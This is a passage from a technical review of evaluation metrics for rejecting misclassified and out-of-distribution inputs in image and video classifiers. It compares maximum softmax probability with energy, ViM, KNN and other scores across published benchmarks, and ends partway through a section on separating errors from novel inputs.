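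In the ten-input example, if the two misclassified inputs score 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.75 and 0.50, the pooled in-distribution AUROC rises from 19/21 to 20/21, while the pooled-reject AUROC falls from 22/25 to 14/25.

The usual figure constrains a rejection rule very little, as more extreme orderings show. The table assumes a classifier with 80% accuracy and a score that completely separates the groups in one order or another.

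| Order of the groups, highest scores first | Pooled in-distribution AUROC | Correct against misclassified | Correct against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, misclassified, OOD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct, OOD, misclassified | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Misclassified, correct, OOD | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In both orderings that start with correct inputs, a threshold can accept all the correct inputs and reject everything else, yet their pooled figures differ by twenty points. A perfect rejection rule can therefore have a pooled in-distribution AUROC as low as the classifier's accuracy. The ordering that starts with misclassified inputs has a perfect pooled figure but is useless for finding errors.

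Real scores are less extreme, but their $\mathrm{AUROC}(M,O)$ is usually low enough to improve substantially. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, every OOD detector it tested was much better at separating novel images from correctly classified images than from misclassified ones. At 76% accuracy, raising $\mathrm{AUROC}(M,O)$ by a little over four points adds one point to the pooled figure, even if nothing else improves. Yang and colleagues found that the largest logit's small lead over MSP came from this kind of change.

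The weight also complicates comparisons between classifiers. Suppose that, for two classifiers, correctly classified inputs outscore OOD inputs in 92% of pairs and misclassified inputs do so in 60%. The pooled figure is 85.6% if the first classifier has 80% accuracy and 90.4% if the second has 95%. This difference of almost five points comes entirely from the second classifier making fewer errors, but a reader would probably credit that classifier with better detection of novel inputs.

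Krumpl and colleagues consider a high $\mathrm{AUROC}(M,O)$ desirable because it suggests that a score responds to a real change in the data and not just to how hard an image is to classify. This aim is sensible for a detector of new classes, and pooled in-distribution AUROC is a suitable measure for it. The aim does not apply to a system that only has to withhold wrong answers.

### Thresholds set on different groups

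The false positive rate (FPR) averages in the same way only if the threshold stays fixed. When the threshold accepts 95% of the correct inputs, the FPR for all rejects together is $w$ times the FPR for misclassified inputs plus $1-w$ times the FPR for OOD inputs. The usual FPR in OOD detection has no such formula, because pooling correct and misclassified inputs changes the threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, uses this usual definition, where the threshold must accept 95% of all in-distribution images.

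That requirement forces the rule to accept errors. Take 1,000 in-distribution inputs and a classifier with 80% accuracy, so that 800 are correct and 200 are misclassified. The threshold has to accept 950 inputs. Even if it accepts all 800 correct ones, the other 150 must be errors, and 150 out of 200 is 75%. In general, the share of errors accepted is at least

$$\frac{0.95-a}{1-a}=1-\frac{0.05}{1-a}$$

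whenever accuracy is below 95%.

| Accuracy | Smallest possible share of errors accepted |
|---|---|
| 60% | 87.5% |
| 70% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% |

When a classifier is 80% accurate, a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs must accept at least 75% of the classifier's errors, however well the score recognises them. A score that cannot tell errors from correct predictions accepts about 95% of the errors. Perfect and useless scores therefore differ by only twenty percentage points, which makes this threshold a bad place to judge error detection.

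Accepting so many errors also requires a lower threshold, which raises the FPR for OOD inputs, most of all for detectors that give errors low scores. Consider two more invented detectors, X and Y, which give identical scores to the 800 correct inputs and to a set of OOD inputs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct inputs, both accept 30% of the OOD inputs. They differ only in how they score the 200 errors. X scores all of them below every OOD input, while Y spreads them evenly among the correct inputs.

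| Threshold accepts 95% of | Group | Accepted by X | Accepted by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs | Misclassified | 0% | 95% |
| Correct inputs | OOD | 30% | 30% |
| All in-distribution inputs | Misclassified | 75% | 95% |
| All in-distribution inputs | OOD | 100% | 30% |

X is the better basis for a rejection rule because it can reject every misclassified input while accepting no more OOD inputs than Y. But to accept 950 in-distribution inputs, the threshold on X must be low enough to let in some misclassified ones, and every OOD input scores above that threshold. The standard figure therefore makes X look much worse than Y.

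Some papers instead set the threshold to reject 95% of OOD inputs and count every misclassified input the rule rejects as a false positive. X rejects all 200 misclassified inputs at that threshold, so its FPR would be at least 20% even if it accepted every correctly classified input.

The same detector on the same images can therefore have an FPR of 30% in one paper and 100% in another. Converting one figure into the other requires the individual scores, or at least the share of each group accepted at each threshold. Papers seldom report these, and the accuracy alone is not enough.

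### When pooling does no harm

Pooled-reject AUROC is a fair summary if the test set contains errors and novel inputs in the same proportions as in deployment, those proportions are stable, and accepting an error does as much harm as accepting a novel input. A camera used on the same production line for a year might come close to meeting these conditions. If the harms differ, weighting by proportion alone is wrong, and the evaluator has to use risk instead.

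Pooling is also safe for choosing between two scores on the same classifier when one is better at separating correct inputs from both errors and OOD inputs. A weighted average then favours that score at every $w$, so the choice does not depend on the proportions. The lead on errors must be larger than its sampling error, which can be a couple of points when there are only a few hundred errors. A lead in AUROC also does not guarantee a lead at the threshold in use, because two ROC curves can cross.

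Pooled in-distribution AUROC lacks this protection. Suppose a new score separates correct inputs from errors better and also raises $\mathrm{AUROC}(C,O)$ from 90% to 92%. If it ranks errors lower than before, $\mathrm{AUROC}(M,O)$ might fall from 70% to 55%. At 80% accuracy, the pooled figure then drops from 86% to 84.6%, even though the score improves both comparisons that matter to a rejection rule. A higher pooled figure is guaranteed only if the new score separates OOD inputs better from both errors and correct inputs.

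Pooling hides less when the classifier is accurate. Pooled in-distribution AUROC differs from $\mathrm{AUROC}(C,O)$ by $1-a$ times the gap between $\mathrm{AUROC}(C,O)$ and $\mathrm{AUROC}(M,O)$. With a gap of thirty points, the difference is about seven points at 76% accuracy but less than one at 97%. For a very accurate classifier, the pooled figure therefore closely approximates how well the score separates correctly classified inputs from out-of-distribution ones, but it doesn't show whether the score can be used to find the few remaining errors.

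## Do out-of-distribution detectors also catch wrong predictions?

Scores designed to detect OOD inputs are usually worse than maximum softmax probability (MSP) at finding wrong predictions on familiar classes, and some do no better than chance. Researchers have found this on small and large image classifiers and, more recently, on models that combine images with text or video with motion. Most exceptions are methods that train the classifier differently or average several classifiers.

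### Why MSP tracks correctness

A classifier usually learns by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true class across the training data. Cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax shares match the real class frequencies. Suppose that 70% of the familiar pictures resembling a certain blurred one show lions and 30% show tigers. The best shares are then 0.70 and 0.30, and the label "lion" is right 70% of the time. If a classifier had learned these frequencies perfectly, its MSP would be the probability that its label is correct, and no other score computed from the same picture could rank correct and misclassified inputs better.

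Real classifiers only approximate the frequencies, so some improvement is possible. But Xia and Bouganis conclude from this argument that a score that departs from the softmax output should be worse at separating correct from misclassified inputs, even if it is better at detecting OOD inputs.

The argument does not extend to novel inputs. A lion-or-tiger classifier never trains on leopards, so training does not make its MSP on a leopard match any frequency. Kim and colleagues found that their classifiers assigned most of the probability for pictures of textures to one class, "forest". Designers of OOD detectors therefore turned to other information inside the network.

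### What the other scores measure

In the formulas below, $v_k$ is the logit for class $k$, $\pi$ is the vector of softmax probabilities, $K$ is the number of classes, and $z$ is the vector of last-hidden-layer features from which the network computes the logits. For every formula, a higher value means more trust.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_k \pi_k$ | The share of the top class |
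| Negative entropy | $\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$ | How far the shares concentrate on a few classes |
| Largest logit | $\max_k v_k$ | The evidence for the top class, whatever the evidence for its rivals |
| Energy | $\log \sum_k \exp v_k$ | The total evidence for all listed classes |
| Feature norm | $\lVert z\rVert_1$ | The overall strength of the features |
| Residual | $-\lVert z^{\perp}\rVert_2$ | How little of $z$ lies outside the directions typical of the training data |
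| ViM | $\log \sum_k \exp v_k - c\,\lVert z^{\perp}\rVert_2$ | Energy and Residual together |
| Gradnorm | $\lVert \pi - 1/K\rVert_1\,\lVert z\rVert_1$ | How uneven the shares are, times the strength of the features |
| KNN | minus the distance from $z$ to its $k$-th nearest training example | Closeness to familiar examples, after scaling all feature lists to the same length |
| Mahalanobis | $-\min_k (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$ | Closeness to the nearest class average $\mu_k$, allowing for the spread $\Sigma$ |

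The constant $c$ in ViM brings the two parts of the score to a similar scale. It is the average largest logit on familiar data divided by the average size of $z^{\perp}$. Gradnorm's designers derived their score from the gradients used in training, but Xia and Bouganis point out that the Gradnorm score reduces to the product in the table.

Energy uses the same logits as MSP, so it is not obvious why it should be worse at finding errors. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives

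$$\log \mathrm{MSP} = \max_k v_k - \log\sum_k \exp v_k .$$

The last term is the energy. If two inputs have the same largest logit, the one with the higher energy therefore has the lower MSP. Evidence for a second class raises the energy, but it is also a reason to doubt the predicted label.

The four pictures from the lion-or-tiger example show the effect. The invented logits below reproduce the MSPs used for them earlier.

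| Picture | Logit for lion | Logit for tiger | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lion, labelled "lion" | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 6.0 |
| Blurred tiger, labelled "lion" | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.62 | 7.5 |
| Leopard | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| Car | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 3.7 |

Energy is a perfect OOD detector here, because both familiar pictures score above both novel ones. But the blurred tiger has many features of both cats and scores highest, so any threshold that accepts the lion also accepts the tiger. In practice, the largest logit varies widely between inputs, and energy and MSP mostly rise and fall together, so energy still finds many errors.

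The feature norm, Residual and KNN do not use the predicted class. If two pictures of big cats lie equally close to the training data, KNN gives them the same score even if the classifier has mislabelled one of them.

### Early evidence from ten methods

Kim and colleagues based their small-image benchmark on CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups of five, such as flowers or large carnivores. They trained classifiers on two classes from each group and used the other three as near-OOD inputs. The far-OOD inputs were house numbers, scenes, textures and random noise. Their larger benchmark uses 200 ImageNet classes as in-distribution inputs, another 200 related classes as near-OOD inputs, and pictures of food, objects and places as far-OOD inputs.

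Kim and colleagues compared MSP on an ordinary classifier with ten methods, of which two were designed to find errors, five to detect OOD inputs and three to improve confidence generally. For errors, they reported the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). This is the average of the error rates among the most confident 1% of in-distribution test images, the most confident 2% and so on up to all of them. They multiply it by 1,000, so an AURC of 75 is an average error rate of 7.5%. They preferred AURC to AUROC because differently trained classifiers make different errors.

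The table shows some of the results on small images. The AUROCs are the usual pooled OOD-detection figures.

| Method | Accuracy | AURC for errors (lower is better) | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.4% | 75 | 72.2% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| ODIN | 74.4% | 89 | 72.8% | 75.0% | 70.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 94 | 71.1% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
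| Energy fine-tuning | 68.9% | 162 | 65.6% | 93.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenMax | 74.0% | 163 | 64.2% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| CRL | 75.2% | 69 | 73.0% | 78.4% | 71.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 79.5% | 47 | 75.5% | 81.4% | 77.5% |

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over its classes when it sees extra pictures from outside them. This almost solved detection of textures and house numbers, but it did not improve detection of near-OOD images, and the AURC for errors worsened from 75 to 94. Energy fine-tuning also improved detection of textures and house numbers, but it worsened the AURC more, to 162. It too trains on outside pictures, so these results do not describe the post-hoc energy score.

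Part of these increases comes from lower accuracy, since a classifier with more errors has a higher AURC even if it ranks them perfectly. With error rate $e$, a perfect ranking has no errors until coverage reaches $1-e$, and averaging the error rate over all coverages gives a minimum AURC of $e+(1-e)\ln(1-e)$. Multiplied by 1,000, this is 36 for the ordinary classifier and 41 for the one with outlier exposure. The higher minimum explains about 5 of the 19 points, and most of the rest must come from worse ranking. ODIN divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and slightly alters the input, but it keeps the classifier's labels, so its increase to 89 must come entirely from worse ranking.

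On the larger benchmark, ODIN, energy fine-tuning and OpenMax again had worse AURCs than MSP. ReAct, which clips unusually strong features, also did worse than MSP on errors, raising the AURC from 42 to 67, although it raised the AUROC for pictures of places from 83% to 86%. Outlier exposure lowered the AURC to 34 and raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.2%. The outside pictures here came from 394 other ImageNet classes. Kim and colleagues infer that the method is sensitive to the choice of outside pictures, which limits its usefulness because nobody can curate such a collection by hand at scale.

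### The same classifier with different scores

Seven of the ten methods needed their own training, so their results mix the effect of the confidence score with the effect of a different classifier. Xia and Bouganis kept the classifier fixed and changed only the score. They trained ResNet-50 on the same 200 ImageNet classes and averaged the results over five runs. The network misclassified 19% of the test images. The table gives the AUROC and the false positive rate (FPR) at 95% recall, always with correctly classified inputs as the group to accept. The OOD columns are averages over nine datasets.

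| Score | AUROC, misclassified | FPR, misclassified | AUROC, OOD | FPR, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 52.1% | 91.0% | 43.3% |
| Negative entropy | 90.1% | 54.1% | 91.8% | 38.2% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 69.8% | 92.1% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 78.1% | 92.3% | 38.1% |
| Gradnorm | 60.2% | 87.9% | 85.2% | 44.4% |

Compared with MSP, Energy and ViM gain about one point of AUROC on OOD inputs but lose eight to ten points on errors. Gradnorm is worse than MSP on all four figures. The feature norm alone and Residual have AUROCs of 48% and 47.6% for errors, so neither is useful for finding them. Negative entropy, which like MSP is computed from the softmax probabilities, has the smallest loss on errors in the table relative to its gain on OOD inputs. Its FPR is five points lower than MSP's on OOD inputs and two points higher on errors.

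The OOD averages conceal large differences between sets, above all for ViM. These are the FPRs at 95% recall of correct inputs:

| OOD set | MSP | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related ImageNet classes | 59.7% | 68.7% | 80.3% |
| iNaturalist (wild species) | 33.2% | 31.7% | 57.0% |
| Caltech-45 (objects) | 42.7% | 38.6% | 54.7% |
| Openimage-O (varied photographs) | 43.6% | 46.3% | 43.8% |
| ImageNet-O (images chosen to fool a network) | 59.8% | 61.9% | 46.2% |
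| Colonoscopy video | 26.5% | 14.2% | 44.6% |
| Colorectal tissue | 30.3% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Textures | 36.6% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Random noise | 56.8% | 29.1% | 0.3% |

ViM accepts almost no random noise but 80% of the images from related classes. Without the noise images, its average FPR over the other eight sets would be 42.9%, slightly worse than the 41.6% for MSP, so its apparent advantage on OOD inputs depends on a kind of input that few classifiers will ever receive. Adding two scores can also make detection worse. On the colonoscopy set, Residual ranks the video frames above the familiar photographs, and adding it to energy raises the FPR from 14% to 45%.

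Energy's advantage over MSP also comes from images that look nothing like the training classes, such as tissue, textures and noise. When the novel images come from ImageNet classes related to the training classes, Energy accepts nine percentage points more of them than MSP does.

Xia and Bouganis split the change in FPR into its parts to find out why energy, ViM and Gradnorm do better than MSP on the usual OOD-detection measure. Most of the improvement came from the scores of misclassified inputs moving closer to those of correct ones, and less came from better separation of OOD inputs from correct inputs. This is clearest on the iNaturalist images, which energy separates from correct inputs no better than MSP does (AUROC of 94.1% versus 94.2%). Energy still beats MSP at ordinary OOD detection on these images because it gives misclassified inputs higher scores, which raises the threshold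 that accepts 95% of all in-distribution inputs.

Some of the energy score's gain is real, since its average FPR for OOD inputs fell by eight points when they were compared only with correctly classified inputs. But its FPR for misclassified inputs rose by almost 18 points. By the weighted average from the previous section, the energy score would let through fewer unwanted inputs overall only if misclassified inputs made up less than about 31% of the inputs that should be rejected.

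The same pattern appeared on two smaller networks. The figures below come from a longer version of the study, *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024), which added satellite images as a tenth OOD set.

| Score | AUROC for errors, MobileNetV2 | AUROC for errors, DenseNet-121 | FPR for OOD, MobileNetV2 | FPR for OOD, DenseNet-121 |
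|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.6% | 90.3% | 38.6% | 38.8% |
| Energy | 81.9% | 82.1% | 34.3% | 36.7% |
| ViM | 80.2% | 76.6% | 51.4% | 42.1% |
| Gradnorm | 65.3% | 50.2% | 38.7% | 61.9% |

On these networks, ViM is worse than MSP even at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, the task it was designed for. The longer version also tested KNN on ResNet-50. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correctly classified inputs, KNN accepted only 3% of the colorectal tissue images, but 88% of the misclassified inputs and 89% of the images from related classes. The last two groups lie close to the training data, so distance from that data does little to separate them from correctly classified inputs.

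The two authors used these results to design SIRC, a combination of scores meant to keep the softmax's ability to find errors.

### A wider range of failures

Nine sets of novel images test only one kind of failure. A classifier can also fail on blurred pictures, or on a breed of dog it never trained on, even if "dog" is one of its classes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* covers these cases too, using six datasets that include wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and slides of lymph-node tissue. For some datasets, the test images include 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, unfamiliar sub-classes of familiar classes, or new classes both near to and far from the familiar ones. The scores it tests come from research on errors, OOD detection and uncertainty in general. Its protocol removes misclassified familiar inputs from the new-class tests, so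 those tests measure how well a score separates correctly classified inputs from OOD inputs.

No method beat the softmax baselines across this range. Either MSP or MSP averaged over 50 passes with random parts of the network switched off was the best score, or close to it, on every ordinary test set and under every change of conditions that kept the same classes. On the wildlife photographs, MSP had an AURC of 62 for ordinary errors, and the largest logit had 90. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 70 and 88.

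OOD scores outperformed MSP mainly on far-OOD inputs. With small ImageNet pictures as the new classes for a CIFAR-100 classifier, the largest logit had an AURC of 270, against 321 for MSP. With house numbers it was slightly worse than MSP, at 544 against 533. According to the study's text, the advantage disappears on near-OOD inputs, with one exception. The study's figures for the Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet are somewhat better than this description suggests. With CIFAR-10 as near-OOD input for CIFAR-100, the score had an AURC of 219, against 238 for MSP. On ordinary errors in the wildlife photographs, though, it did worse than MSP, at 188 against 86.

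A score designed to find errors can be just as erratic. ConfidNet trains an extra part of the network to predict whether the classifier's label is right. It lowered the AURC from 10 to 5 on the tissue slides but raised it from 62 to 143 on the wildlife photographs.

Jaeger and colleagues, who ran the study, also found that rounding makes MSP look worse in many comparisons. Computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, which rounds a share within about 0.00000003 of 1 to exactly 1. This happens when the largest logit is about 17 higher than the next. Confident networks often produce such gaps, and MSP can't rank the inputs rounded to 1 against each other. On CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the vision transformer's test images, and the AUROC of MSP for finding errors was 86% with 32 bits, 95% with 64 and 69% with 16. Energy and the largest logit are computed without the softmax, so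 they don't have this problem. If either beats MSP at finding errors on a large, accurate network, it is therefore worth checking for rounding first.

### Vision-language and video models

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, can classify images without further training by comparing each image with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Applying a softmax to these similarities gives an MSP. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on 17 datasets in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* and found that MSP often detected wrong predictions better than more elaborate OOD scores, such as energy and the largest logit. So the pattern does not depend on training a classifier for the specific classes it predicts.

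*ViLU* (2025) reports that maximum concept matching (MCM), a score proposed for detecting OOD inputs with CLIP, was a strong baseline for finding errors on 13 datasets. This fits the mechanism, though it seems to contradict the pattern, because MCM is the largest value in a softmax over the similarities. MCM did poorly where CLIP did. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, CLIP was right only 36% of the time and MCM's AUROC for errors was 64%. Methods that learned from data or modelled uncertainty explicitly did better there.

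For video, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, trained models to recognise actions from video frames and from optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. These were the AUROCs for separating correct from wrong predictions:

| Dataset | MSP | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 88.3% | 85.7% | 85.0% |
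| EPIC-Kitchens | 76.5% | 76.9% | 76.7% |
| HAC | 89.3% | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Kinetics-600 | 87.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

MSP leads clearly on three datasets, and the three scores are practically equal on EPIC-Kitchens. The order reverses for OOD detection. With HMDB51 as the in-distribution data and four other datasets as OOD inputs, energy had an average AUROC of 92.6% and MSP had 90.1%. As usual, this AUROC pools correct and misclassified in-distribution inputs, so some of energy's lead may come from ranking the misclassified ones higher, but that can hardly explain all of it. The model was 87% accurate, so for errors alone to produce the 2.5-point lead, their AUROC against OOD inputs would have to be about 20 points higher with energy than with MSP.

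On HAC, however, energy has a lower FPR than MSP (59% versus 67%). But all the percentages reported for this classifier are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that the test set contained only 39 errors and that the difference is three videos.

Pretraining on very large datasets makes the OOD results in these comparisons harder to interpret. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues plotted the OOD-detection AUROC of MSP against accuracy for many ImageNet classifiers. The two rose together up to roughly 75% accuracy. Above that, AUROC varied more between models, and the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger dataset from which the OOD test images came, and their AUROCs jumped while their accuracy barely changed. These models had already been trained on the "novel" classes, even though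 those classes were not among their final labels.

The pattern has held up well for images and video. Krumpl and colleagues even report that a score called GRAM detects OOD inputs with an AUROC of 89.7% but errors with an AUROC of 50.0%, the same as guessing. None of these experiments test language models, so they do not show whether the pattern holds there.

### Methods that improve both

Detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs do not always conflict, because MSP itself can improve at both. Deep ensembles are the clearest example. Kim and colleagues averaged the softmax shares of five separately trained networks and used the largest average share as the score. On small images, as the earlier table shows, the AURC for errors fell from 75 to 47 and every OOD figure rose. Part of the drop in AURC came from a five-point gain in accuracy, which lowered the minimum AURC from 36 to 23, but the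 distance above the minimum also shrank, from 39 to 25. On the larger benchmark, the AURC fell from 42 to 30, and the AUROC for near-OOD images rose from 77.5% to 79.1%. The near-OOD gain came from higher confidence on familiar images, since the ensemble gave near-OOD images about the same confidence as a single network did. The method requires training and running five networks.

CRL, one of the two methods designed to catch errors, trains a single network to be more confident on training images it has classified correctly more often. It lowered the AURC and slightly raised the near-OOD AUROC on both benchmarks, but the AUROC fell a little for scenes and random noise.

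Liu and colleagues obtained larger gains on video. They noticed that when a model combining frames and motion was wrong, its confidence was often lower than the confidence from frames or motion alone. Their method, ACR, penalises such drops during training. It also swaps some features between the two inputs to create artificial failures, and trains the model to treat these as partly unknown. The confidence score remains MSP. On HMDB51, the AUROC for errors rose from 88.3% to 92.0% and the FPR fell from 52% to 42%. The average FPR for OOD inputs, again with MSP, fell from 36% to 24%. When the test set contained both errors and OOD videos to reject, the FPR fell from 39% to 20%.

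The artificial examples may explain the difference from outlier exposure. According to Liu and colleagues, outlier exposure detects errors poorly because it compresses the confidence of familiar inputs, which leaves a smaller gap between correct and wrong predictions. Their swapped examples range from nearly familiar to clearly strange, and the training target changes with the amount swapped. ACR did not improve every result, though, and with energy as the score and EPIC-Kitchens as the OOD set, it lowered the AUROC from 97.7% to 96.6%.

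*Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that a method trained to find errors in CLIP's predictions also improved OOD detection. The method learns from artificial features that it pushes away from the descriptions of the listed classes. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, its FPR was 4.5 points lower and its AUROC 0.6 points higher than those of methods that only tune the text descriptions for accuracy.

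Features can also help find errors without retraining the classifier, provided the score compares them with the predicted class. Dong and colleagues averaged the features of 16 labelled images per class to form a prototype. When CLIP labels a picture "seaplane", their score is the MSP plus the picture's similarity to the seaplane prototype. If the picture shows a dog, that similarity will probably be low. Their score raised the AUROC for errors by up to nine points over existing scores. KNN and Residual measure only whether a picture resembles the training data in general, so they can miss a mislabelled dog that resembles the training data.

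Training can improve accuracy and OOD detection without improving the detection of wrong predictions. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 classifier normally and another with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels. CutMix slightly raised accuracy and made images of handwritten digits easier to detect as OOD, but it worsened the AURC for errors on CIFAR-100 when MSP was the score.

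## When does it matter whether a rejected input is misclassified or novel?

The difference matters only if misclassified and novel inputs get different treatment after rejection. If every rejected input goes to the same doctor for a fresh diagnosis, AUROC(M,O), the AUROC for separating misclassified from OOD inputs, doesn't affect how good the rule is. This AUROC matters if novel inputs need a different response, such as collecting data on a new class or checking whether a camera has failed.

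Xia and Bouganis consider the case where all rejected inputs are treated the same way. They acknowledge the common argument that a model should distinguish uncertainty about the class of a familiar input from uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar one, but reply that confusing the two may do no harm in SCOD, because the rule should reject both. This holds even if accepting a novel input is more harmful than accepting a misclassified one. The share of each group that the rule accepts then matters, but comparing each group with the correctly classified inputs already measures that.

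### Ambiguity and novelty

Research on rejection has long distinguished two causes. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) use "ambiguity rejection" for abstaining where a model cannot recover the true relationship between inputs and classes, and "novelty rejection" for abstaining on an input that is too different from the training examples. Some earlier authors called the second kind outlier or distance rejection.

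More training data doesn't always resolve ambiguity. A blurred photograph may lack the stripes that would identify a tiger, in which case only a sharper photograph would help. The model may also be too simple, for example if it draws a straight boundary between classes that only a curve can separate. Novel inputs arise because the training set cannot cover every situation, conditions change over time, sensors break, and people sometimes construct inputs to mislead a classifier.

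These causes do not correspond exactly to the misclassified and OOD groups. If 70% of the pictures resembling a certain blurred one show lions, the label "lion" is right for most of them, but a strict rule rejects them all as ambiguous. A misclassified input can also be an unusual member of a familiar class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a handwritten 5 that a classifier read as a 0. The detector flagged it as OOD because few training examples lay near it. A person checking the flag would see that it looked quite different from the nearest 0s, and that the nearest examples from another class were 5s. Unlike a novel input, which would match none of these examples, the digit matched the 5s well, so the reviewer could recover the right label.

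*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to obtain both kinds of rejection for classifiers with two classes. The method pairs the new input with each label in turn and computes the share of examples that are at least as strange as that pair. It keeps every label whose share exceeds a chosen level $\varepsilon$. The rule accepts the prediction if one label is kept, rejects the input as ambiguous if both are kept, and rejects it as novel if neither is.

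Suppose the shares for "lion" and "tiger" are 0.40 and 0.01 for the clear lion, 0.30 and 0.20 for the blurred tiger, and 0.02 and 0.01 for the leopard. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the rule accepts the lion, rejects the tiger as ambiguous and rejects the leopard as novel. But the kind of rejection depends on $\varepsilon$. At 0.25 the rule keeps only the label "lion" for the blurred tiger, so it accepts the wrong answer. At 0.35 it keeps neither label and rejects the tiger as novel. The method guarantees that the true label of a familiar input is missing with probability $\varepsilon$, so at most 5% of familiar inputs would get a novelty rejection at $\varepsilon=0.05$. It does not guarantee that a leopard will get one.

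### What happens after a rejection

*CHILD* (2026) studies a hospital system in which physicians can review only a limited percentage of cases as they arrive. Physicians give a diagnosis or judge whether the case falls within the system's intended use, and the system compares the answer with its list of classes, so physicians don't have to decide whether a case is OOD. The same kind of review can therefore settle an ambiguous case or identify a novel one. If physicians could review every rejected case, the score would not need to separate the two groups beforehand.

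Separating misclassified inputs from novel ones saves work when different people handle the two groups. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 cases, of which 100 are novel, and its classifier is 95% accurate on the rest. That makes 9,405 correct predictions and 495 errors. A rule that rejects all the errors, all the novel cases and 5% of the correct predictions would reject about 1,065 cases. Without separation, a specialist looking for unlisted diseases would have to review about eleven rejected cases for each novel one.

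A score that sorted the novel cases to one end of this queue would shorten the search. AUROC(M,O) measures only part of that ability, because almost half of the queue consists of correct predictions with unusually low confidence. A better test would compare the novel cases with everything else that the rule rejected. An AUROC of 20% is as useful for sorting as one of 80%, since the specialist can start from the other end, but only the higher value improves the pooled in-distribution AUROC.

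Separating misclassified inputs from novel ones also matters when an alarm uses rejections to detect changed conditions. A broken camera and a run of difficult familiar inputs both increase rejections, and an operator cannot tell which has happened from a score that mixes the two.

### Uncertainty in the data and uncertainty from lack of data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself, such as when two classes overlap, and collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to settle on one model. The usual argument is that high aleatoric uncertainty should indicate an ambiguous input, and high epistemic uncertainty a novel one.

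To estimate them, one can compare the softmax shares $\pi_\theta$ from several plausible versions of a model, each with its own parameters $\theta$. Entropy, $H$, is higher when the shares are more even, and it splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[\pi_\theta]\big)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(\pi_\theta)\big]+I(y;\theta).$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged shares. The average entropy of the separate versions is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, $I(y;\theta)$, is the epistemic part, which grows as the versions disagree more.

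Suppose two networks both give a blurred tiger class probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50. The total entropy is 0.69, all of it aleatoric. For a leopard, one network gives 0.95 and 0.05 and the other gives 0.05 and 0.95. The averaged probabilities are again 0.50 and 0.50, so the total entropy is still 0.69, but 0.20 of it is aleatoric and 0.49 is epistemic. The epistemic part therefore separates the two pictures, even though the MSP of the averaged probabilities is 0.50 for both.

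In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about which of the listed labels is right. With unlimited in-distribution training data, the plausible versions of a model would converge and this uncertainty would disappear, even for inputs that fit none of the labels, such as leopards. To test this, they trained the last layer of a network to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks while tracking the uncertainty in its parameters. As the training data grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary model.

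The objection is strongest for a small model like this last layer, because the data can determine its parameters. A large network can fit all the familiar inputs in many ways that differ on other inputs, so separately trained networks might still make different predictions for leopards. But whether they do depends on how they generalise, and nothing guarantees that their predictions will differ on every novel input.

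### How well do existing scores separate errors from novel inputs?

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, measured this separation while studying the effects of wrong training labels, which are common when labels come from crowdworkers or web pages. They trained three types of network on 22 sets of labels for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of clothing. Four sets were clean, and the rest contained between 9% and 40% wrong labels, some from real annotation mistakes and some artificial. With three random starts and two saved versions of each network, this gave 396 classifiers. They ran 20 post-hoc detectors on each, with seven OOD sets, and used clean test labels to decide which predictions were correct.

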